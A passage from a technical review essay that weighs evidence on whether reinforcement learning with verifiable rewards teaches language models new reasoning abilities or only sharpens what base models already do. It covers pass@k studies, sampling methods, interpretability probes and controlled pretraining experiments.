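Other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning rarely reaches answers the base model could not. According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), Karan and Du showed in 2025 that better sampling from base models, with no training, can approach or beat RLVR models on several reasoning benchmarks. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds that training mostly helps models finish and answer reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. Because a score at one attempt depends partly on whether the model finishes within its token limit, the paper counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. This test should overcount new abilities, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would miss it eight times in a row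 about two-thirds of the time. That makes the small number it found more convincing.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but the evidence is much weaker than that. In an experiment that cost about three dollars, RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

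### Lucky answers

Pass@k checks only the final answer, so a model with enough attempts can score by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If the base model leads at high k because of guesses like these, the crossing curves are weak evidence about reasoning.

Yue and colleagues tested this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 hardest problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The curves still crossed on the 18 of 30 problems that remained. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 clear cases and the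 trained model for 4 of 6.

These samples are small, and the standard for a sound solution may have been loose. One of the two base-model answers printed as correct is to a problem about town residents who own four kinds of object. The method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73.

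The code results are better evidence against the lucky-answer objection, because the curves crossed there too and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident. Luck probably inflates the base model's scores on some math benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Another objection to pass@k applies even when every correct answer rests on good reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k measures a model's ability poorly because it ignores reliability. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. In the invented example above, the base model scores 99.4% on pass@256 and the trained model scores 70%. With τ set to 50%, the base model covers none of the problems and the trained model covers 70%. On a set of probability problems, Cover@τ also ranked several RLVR methods differently from pass@k.

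Pass@k at a high k is the right measure of whether training taught the model something it could not do before. A measure of reliability is usually better for judging whether the model has become more useful, unless the user has a good way to check many answers.

### What the theory rules out

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, offer a proof that this kind of training cannot create a capacity that the base model lacked. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. In their account, RLHF moves a model towards a reweighted version of its base model, as in the formula that Li and Liu discuss, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They regard RLVR as a variant of RLHF and take the proof to explain Yue and colleagues' results.

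The proof is valid under its own definition of capacity, but it has almost no bearing on real models. A language model gives almost every answer some probability above zero, so a base model has this kind of capacity for almost any question, and a proof that training can't add to it is trivial. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) has the same problem because it defines a model's boundary as what the model can solve with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that typing random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but argue that their results matter because base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts.

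The useful claim is therefore about which answers the base model can reach in a limited number of attempts, as in Li and Liu's definition of elicitation. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in two, it has only reweighted answers the model could already give, but in practice no one could have obtained the correct one from the base model.

A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as having a fixed set of solution strategies that it uses across many problems, and RLVR as shifting weight between them. A shift that helps on some problems must then hurt on at least one other. With one exception, no update that raises pass@1 can also match or beat the base model's pass@k at every k. Requiring that no problem get worse keeps the two models' pass@k curves from crossing, but it also prevents the gain if each strategy suits only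 certain problems.

This fits Yue and colleagues' main results well. However, the theorem assumes that training only changes how often the model uses each strategy. Real training changes parameters that the model uses for every problem, so it can also change how well the model carries out a strategy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) acknowledges that its theory leaves out such effects between problems. The strongest evidence that RLVR can widen the range of problems a model can solve comes from experiments where these effects matter.

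### Reliable steps make new chains

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a long solution needs every step to be right. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a five-step problem is

0.3^5 ≈ 0.24%.

Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% gives

0.7^5 ≈ 16.8%.

The model has only become better at steps it could already do, but it now solves problems that it almost never solved before. The effect is larger for problems with more steps. At ten steps, the chance of solving a problem rises from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35.

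To test this, they made up problems in four algebraic systems that are unlikely to have appeared in pretraining. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They used RLVR to train instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems and no multi-step ones, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps.

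After training, the models solved 22.6% of the test problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the problems they solved was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96 after training. The trained models also stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts rose.

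Wang and colleagues call this a genuinely new capability, but even in their own example, whether it is new depends on the sampling budget. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem would produce at least one correct answer in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. More sampling could therefore do much of what training did for chains of five steps, but no realistic number of attempts would be enough for chains of ten. A weaker form of the capabilities claim still holds, because the parts came from the model's earlier training, but the ability to combine them reliably did not.

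In the experiment, the Llama and Gemma models also became worse at some single steps they had previously mastered, while Qwen lost very little. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the training objective, which rewards a higher average but does not protect any particular skill.

### A puzzle no attempt had solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report the clearest case of a model learning to solve problems it could not solve before. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so neither could have been in the pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors.

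The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures imply that its average chance of success was below about 0.02%. Ordinary RLVR also failed, because every attempt received zero reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

Sun and colleagues got past this in stages:

- They first rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed, so that a partly correct program earned something. The gains leveled off after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program.
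- They then switched to the ordinary reward, which pays only for passing every test. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct.
- After that, its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the test puzzles.

A sudden jump after a long plateau is called grokking. The small share of successes during the plateau seems to have been enough for training to find the strategy and build on it.

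This result is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling. The starting model would have needed thousands of attempts per puzzle, on average, to produce one solution, while the trained model does so reliably. It is uncertain how much the starting model had already learned, because it had been through post-training, and failing 128 times doesn't rule out that a prompt with worked solutions would have helped. The puzzles also come from a single family, and other groups of Manufactoria puzzles were too hard for every model Sun and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.

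The new skill carried over to some new problems. In separate tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of skills they had learned separately. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues conclude that RLVR can either improve existing skills or teach new ones, depending on the reward, the mix of training data and the task's difficulty.

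### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above had 450 steps, which may be too few to show what RLVR can do. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. In the first, the model exploits solutions it already finds, which can narrow the range of problems it can solve. In the second, which comes with prolonged training, it explores more, and that range can grow.

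The best-known evidence for the second stage is ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues. According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, this training helped the model solve tasks that the base model did not solve even with many attempts. Sun and colleagues add that the gains appeared on puzzles about shapes made of letters.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested the ProRL model with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On difficult graph-coloring puzzles, the ProRL model solved 96% in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and did not lose coverage. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%. Training let the model solve some new problems, but overall it lost more than it gained.

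A total such as pass@1,024 can hide these changes. *The Invisible Leash* reports that another RLVR model, AceReason-7B, solved 12 questions on one benchmark, as many as the model it started from. Only 10 of the 12 were the same for both models, so training had added two and lost two. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting such losses directly. Training is most likely to lose the problems that the base model solves only occasionally, which are also the ones where extra attempts help most.

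*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) measured the gains and losses from RLVR separately. During ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a noticeable share of the problems the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks. A drop in the total number of solvable problems after ordinary training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Part of the decline seems to come from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

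*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar effect of difficulty. Sampling more answers per problem during training improved pass@k when the problems were hard, but could reduce it when they were easy. Yue and colleagues also found that sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, though the base model still performed better.

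When a task depends on human judgments, RLVR can also teach a model something that no amount of sampling from the base model reveals. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studied models that rate image quality. The trained models beat their base models at every number of attempts, on every test set. Averaging many ratings from the base model closed only part of the gap. The remaining gap was large on images like those in training and small or absent on others, so much of what the models learned was probably how particular datasets assign scores.

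### Help from a stronger model

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) survey more than 500 works in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* and describe three conditions under which new capabilities appear most reliably. The reward is precise, for example because it comes from running code or checking a formal proof. The task has several steps and allows credit for partial progress. The starting model is neither close to random nor close to perfect. On easier benchmarks, or when only the final answer is rewarded, they find that RLVR mostly amplifies what the model already does. Sun and colleagues' starting model solved none of the puzzles, so it did not meet the third condition, and partial credit had to make up for this.

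A stronger model can also help a model start solving problems it has always failed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, then gives the model a little guidance from a teacher model on a few of them. Once some attempts succeed, ordinary RLVR can reinforce the new approach. This raised pass@256 more consistently than RLVR alone, but the teacher supplied information that the model had not found on its own.

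Distillation depends on a teacher model to supply the training examples. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by its R1 model. The distilled version clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts, whereas a version trained by RLVR did not. This supports Li and Liu's suggestion that examples from a stronger source are a likely way past the ceiling, and it is good evidence that post-training can expand what a particular model can do.

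As with s1 and LIMO, this distillation result is weaker evidence about where the reasoning first came from. If RLVR mostly sharpened what R1's base model could already do, then the solutions that widened the range of problems the smaller model could solve depended heavily on R1's pretraining. If RLVR discovered new strategies in R1, distillation passed those on as well. Comparing the student with its own base model can't distinguish these possibilities.

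## How small is the change that reinforcement learning makes?

Pass@k shows how many problems a model can solve, but not what training changed in its answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the smallest change to a base model's output that reproduces the gain from RLVR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. On the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, its single-attempt score rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried several ways of changing how the base model writes, and measured each by the share of this gain that it recovered:

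recovery = (score with the change − base score) / (trained score − base score).

### Borrowing a few tokens

The main procedure uses two models to generate one answer. At each position, the base model and the trained model both read the text so far and rank the possible next tokens. If both rank the same token first, the base model samples the next token as usual. Otherwise, the procedure uses the trained model's top-ranked token. Both models then continue from the text with that token added.

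The base and trained models' top-ranked tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions raised the base model's score to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH500 problems, the procedure recovered the whole gain for the same model, and 87% to 89% of it for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

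Lin and colleagues had found that instruction tuning also changes few tokens, but they only compared the two models' predictions along a finished answer. Here the base model wrote 96% of the answer itself, which is better evidence that it can carry out most of the steps. Still, the roughly 250 tokens per answer taken from the trained model nearly doubled the average length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's own average of 6,504.

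One AIME problem shows how a single token can matter. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The base model can factor the equation into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives two families of solutions, but all 16 of its attempts were wrong. In one answer that combined the base model's text with tokens borrowed from the trained model, the two families were counted as 51 and 67 pairs and added to get 118. The base model's first choice for the next token would have begun a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The answer continued from "Wait" with a check for overlap between the families, most of which the base model wrote. Both families include (0, 0), so the correct total is 117.

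The same token doesn't always help. On a geometry problem, a borrowed "Wait" led to text questioning an unjustified assumption, but the solution still kept the assumption and reached the wrong answer.

### The opening word and the later choices

Every answer written with tokens borrowed from the trained model began with "Alright", that model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and had it write the rest without borrowed tokens. They also tested rules that insert "Wait", which the trained model writes almost six times per answer on average, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

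| Change to the base model | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00 |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.23 |
| Begins with "Alright", then uses its own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.74 |
| Borrows the trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.44 |
| Writes "Wait" when it starts a new section after a formula | 4.48 |
| Full RLVR training | 19.32 |

The one-word opening "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and forcing "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.61%. Some of the effect may come from the format. The prompt was laid out as a chat, and in 43% of cases "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests the base model was continuing the chat layout and had not yet started on the problem.

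The later choices added 5.2 points, over half of the total gain, to the score from the opening alone. The base model's first choices at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the particular tokens the trained model chose.

The rules for inserting "Wait" did harm because they interrupted sound reasoning as readily as faulty reasoning. One variant inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses the word about that often and benefits from it. "Wait" and similar words are also only a small part of what changes. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the borrowed tokens in these answers were ordinary words, and less than 3% were openings, pauses or the beginnings of words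 such as "re-examine".

Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the mixed procedure 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed procedure solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so accuracy can improve without all the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. The base model solved 61.6%, but the mixed procedure's lead over it could be due to chance. Each mixed attempt also takes more compute, because both models have to run at every position. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RLVR gave the model solutions that the base model couldn't produce.

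### Making likely answers likelier

If RLVR only concentrates a model on answers it already favors, a better way of sampling should do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^α.

Power sampling with any α above 1 makes likely answers more likely, and the experiments used α = 4. The more common method, sampling at a low temperature, sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, which can lead the model away from the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model gives one answer starting with A a probability of 45%, and two answers starting with B 27.5% each. With α = 2, power sampling raises the A answer's probability to 57%. Token-by-token sharpening lowers it to 40%, because B is the more likely first token.

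Calculating the new probabilities exactly would mean going through every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their procedure writes a block of text, rewrites it from a randomly chosen point, and keeps either the old or the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns them. It repeats this ten times before extending the answer by another block. It uses no information about whether an answer is correct. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

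The table gives single-attempt scores in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the coding test HumanEval and the science test GPQA. The RLVR model trained only on math.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RLVR on math | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the RLVR gain on MATH500, although low temperature alone recovered two-thirds of it. Power sampling also beat the trained model on coding. These results are good evidence that the base model already had most of the ability these tests measure. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

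Power sampling did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it on their own models. On MATH500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6%, about the same as ordinary sampling, while always taking the likeliest token scored 16.7% and RLVR scored 23.1%. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for taking the likeliest token and 22.9% for RLVR. Power sampling did no better on the larger Qwen3-8B.

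The results probably disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues already used a lowered temperature for ordinary sampling, which gave their baseline some of the benefit of sharpening. The sampler also handled the long AIME answers badly. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Base models assign high probability to repetitive text, so a method that looks for probable text may well favor it. On hard problems, at least at this length limit, the most probable answer is not reliably correct, and RLVR must be doing more than sharpening.

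### Features inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the hidden state, and researchers interpret it by looking at the tokens on which it is most active. The dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the starting model and every saved stage of reinforcement learning together, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

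The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Over 600 steps of training, about ten features changed substantially. The changes were largest near the output, and the biggest change in layer 27 of 28 was more than four times as large as the biggest in layer 6. The features that grew stronger were mostly active on arithmetic operators, math notation, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that grew weaker were active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting words. However, the autoencoder missed about half of the variation in the hidden states, so other changes could have gone undetected.

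To test whether these features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the starting model's hidden state as it generated answers, a technique called steering. They used a strict score, which requires the correct number in the answer format that training had rewarded, and a lenient score, which accepts the correct number in any format.

| Model | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) | Used the format (%) |
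|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This doesn't match the scores above, where the steered model did slightly better than the trained one. The gain is also mostly in the strict score, which depends on format. The lenient score rose by only 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In this short run, the model mainly learned where to put answers it could already find so that the grader would count them.

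They then tested whether the starting model could already solve the problems that training seemed to fix. Using a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but solved after reinforcement learning. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Single samples were correct 23.5% of the time, so the problems were fairly easy for the model and it already had the skills to solve them, but used those skills unreliably. The result gives little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

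Du and colleagues found that the early plateau came from a shrinking learning rate, and they continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. The lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that better answer formatting can't explain. About 86% of the strengthening of features had happened in the first 50 steps, so the model learned the format quickly and improved its reasoning slowly. They did not report how often the starting model could solve the additional problems when given many attempts, so the gain could be a new skill or a more reliable old one.

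The effect of a small group of features tied to arithmetic is another reason not to call the change cosmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The features faded as the starting model's answer went on, while the trained model kept them active. Training seems to have made the model better at sustaining a computation it could already begin.

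*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes a similar view of larger differences between models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to sort the steps that reasoning models take into categories. They then had a base model write the answer, steering it at each point towards the kind of step indicated by the reasoning model's behavior. The share of the reasoning model's performance that this recovered differed sharply between models trained by reinforcement learning and models distilled from a stronger one, so the title's claim should not be assumed to apply equally to all post-training.

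### Rewards that ignore the answer

Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so any improvement they produce must draw on something the model already had. Shao and colleagues reported such an improvement in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

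The effect did not generalize well. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that it favors habits the model already has, in this case a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
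- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains.
- Other work credits the strength of the starting model. It finds the bias from clipping too small to matter and reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family.

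*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to the charge of contamination by noting that none of its training datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't address the main worry, which is about the test problems. The paper also finds that training with clipping and random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's output is. Less varied output may explain much of the gain on MATH500, since Karan and Du raised the same model's score by 19.4 points just by lowering the temperature.

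The evidence for contamination is strong for this model and benchmark, and it changes what the result means, because a model that recalls a problem from its training text has a latent ability to answer that problem but not necessarily to solve a new one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) nevertheless proposes random-reward training as a way to measure dormant capability. It describes training an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a math problem, and reports that the response depended on the instruction. It suggests that random rewards help when the model can already produce useful behavior from what the prompt contains. With problems written after pretraining, random-reward training could become a useful test of elicitation.

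### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues measure the change by the number of trained parameters. Their method adds a fixed set of random patterns to the model's weights and trains only the strength of each pattern, with many layers sharing the same strengths. Their main result was on grade-school math, but training 13 parameters on harder problems also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 64.6% to 74.6%, and on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 16.0%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 78.2% and 20.0%. Morris and colleagues took the scores from before training and after full training from another team's paper, so differences in testing may explain part of these gaps.

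They explain the efficiency by what a model has to learn in each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning treats every token of an example answer as equally important, including accidents of wording. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and over many attempts the useful part adds up while the noise cancels out. In their grade-school math runs, the model made about 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 trained numbers stored only 208 bits.

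Morris and colleagues theorize that training had to change only the model's style. Larger models came close to their best scores with fewer trained parameters, which gives the theory some support. But Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

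### From "small" to "superficial"

The 4% figure counts the places where the trained model's choices differ from the base model's, but not how hard those choices are to make, as in Hewitt and colleagues' example of the two chess engines. Across 1,920 answers, Zhang and colleagues found 83,710 different substitutions of one token for another, and the 100 most common accounted for only 17% of the total. A short list of replacements therefore couldn't reproduce the change, and the right token would still have to be chosen for each place.

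In their experiment, the trained model made that decision, and it had to read the whole answer to do so. The base model's confidence partly indicated where the important positions were. A classifier that saw only this confidence found 90% of the positions where the two models' predictions differed most, and a little over half of the positions it flagged were correct. But resampling at such positions did not help, because the base model couldn't produce a better replacement.

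The parameter experiments are better evidence for the hypothesis on this point. Thirteen numbers can't hold a list of 83,710 substitutions, so if such a small change to the weights improves choices throughout an answer, the model must already contain most of what it needs to make those choices. But no one has shown that the two results describe the same change. Zhang and colleagues trained all of a base model's weights, while Morris and colleagues made a small adjustment to a model that Alibaba had already tuned.

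The base model failed that problem in all 16 attempts. A defender of the hypothesis can say that it knows how to check for overlapping solutions and only needs a reminder, but knowing when to check is a large part of being good at mathematics. If RLVR teaches a model when to check, it changes few tokens and perhaps few parameters, but the change is not superficial in the sense of affecting only style.

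All of these experiments used small open models, most with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all tested mathematics. The reinforcement learning was also light by the standards of frontier developers. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 460 steps, or about 470,000 attempts, on 8 GPUs. Larger models might need even smaller changes, as Morris and colleagues expect, but longer training might add more, as it did when Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps.

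## How much of a frontier model's generality comes from next-token prediction?

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can translate, write software, summarize contracts, explain chemistry and do mathematics with a single set of weights. Nearly all of that breadth depends on next-token prediction, because nobody has produced it any other way. But even someone with full access to a developer's records could not give a single figure for the share of the finished model's ability that comes from next-token prediction.

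### Why the credit does not divide

Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model and gives them the same test, scored from 0 to 100. These scores are invented.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0 |
| Post-training only | 1 |
| Pretraining only | 30 |
| Both stages | 80 |

Pretraining adds 30 points to the score if it comes first (from 0 to 30) and 79 if it comes after post-training (from 1 to 80), for an average of 54.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Post-training's Shapley value is 25.5, and the two values add up to 80.

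The rule treats the stages evenly, but it adds no information about the model beyond the four scores. Of the 80 points, 49 appear only when the model goes through both stages, and the rule splits them equally between the two. Someone who thinks pretraining accounts for nearly all of the score can point out that the model loses 79 of the 80 points without it, while someone who thinks post-training matters more than that can point out that it raises the score from 30 to 80.

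The split also depends on the test. A base model may do almost as well as the finished model at recalling obscure facts but far worse at following a required format. Anyone putting a figure on "generality" would therefore have to decide how much each kind of task counts.

Real models show the same dependence between stages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The checkpoints differed only in how much earlier training they had received, yet they learned different things. So we can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by subtracting a fixed amount from the final score.

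A narrower question does have an answer: how does the final result change if developers alter one stage and keep the rest the same?

### Why reward training does not start from random weights

In the invented example, post-training alone scores 1, which is realistic for training by reward. A model with random weights picks tokens roughly at random, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would write any particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. Even if many wordings were acceptable, a success would be very unlikely. Every attempt would then earn zero reward, and according to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), training in that case leaves the model unchanged.

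One-token answers would sometimes be right by luck. But the reward would then make that answer more likely for every question, so the easiest thing to learn would probably be to repeat a common answer.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests how much the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how likely a model was to show the desired behavior beforehand. In one set of results, a pass-or-fail reward raised the rate of the behavior from 26.6% to 85.9% in a version of the model that had already practiced it, and from 3.92% to 10.2% in the ordinary model. A third version started at 0.00% and stayed there.

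Pretraining doesn't remove the problem on hard tasks. *What Broke & Why* describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix about 280 real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The developers stabilized the training, but the average reward stayed flat and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. Each attempt took about ten commands and received a single reward at the end, so it was unclear which commands had mattered.

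*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points to reinforcement learning systems outside language modeling that learn complex behavior quickly without pretraining. Board games suit this approach because a random chess player has only a few dozen legal moves each turn, and even random games sometimes end in checkmate. Language is harder because a random string of tokens almost never solves a word problem, and no rules exclude the useless strings.

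Supervised fine-tuning provides a training signal even when a model starts from random weights, because it makes the given answers more probable whether or not the model could have written them. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that models trained this way reached only 1.1% on grade-school math. Supervised fine-tuning is also next-token prediction, on a different and much smaller body of text, so even a success would have been weak evidence that post-training is independent of next-token prediction.

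All of this shows that next-token prediction is necessary with current methods. It doesn't show that next-token prediction contributes the most, because reinforcement learning may need only a few early successes from it. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the starting model never fully succeeded, but credit for partly correct programs was enough for it to start learning.

### An experiment that controls every stage

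In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on text they had generated themselves. This gave them control over all the training data, as Allen-Zhu and Li had with their invented biographies.

The text consisted of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. A program generated a chain of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. One problem gives facts about the schools in three invented cities and asks how many public high schools one of them has. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the final number and every required step were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

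Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. This gave the base model three levels of competence.

| Problems | Operations | Base model with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2–10 | Solves nearly all |
| Edge of competence | 11–14 | Solves some |
| Hard | 15–20 | Solves almost none |

Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to about 200,000 problems, using a different range of difficulty in each run. On familiar problems, every run raised the score on a single attempt but none raised pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found in ordinary models. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on the hard problems, which were longer than any in either stage of training. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the model received too few rewards to learn much.

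Differences in how well pretraining covers the test problems explain much of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling. Pretraining covers school and competition mathematics heavily, so reinforcement learning has little left to add in studies that test on it. It has more to add in studies that test on newly invented puzzles.

A second set of runs varied the pretraining data. The zoo stories had 2 to 20 operations, but the school stories had only two, and they made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text. Reinforcement learning was the same each time, half zoo and half school, with up to 20 operations. The model did not learn to solve long school problems when school stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, but at 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

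One percent of the pretraining text is about 100 million tokens, and 0.1% is about 10 million, more than ten times the size of LIMA's training set. Breadth therefore seems to require some pretraining in each area, though not necessarily examples of the finished skill. The contents of that small share also matter. When 0.1% of the text was school stories of every length, the skill transferred well, even when reinforcement learning included no school stories.

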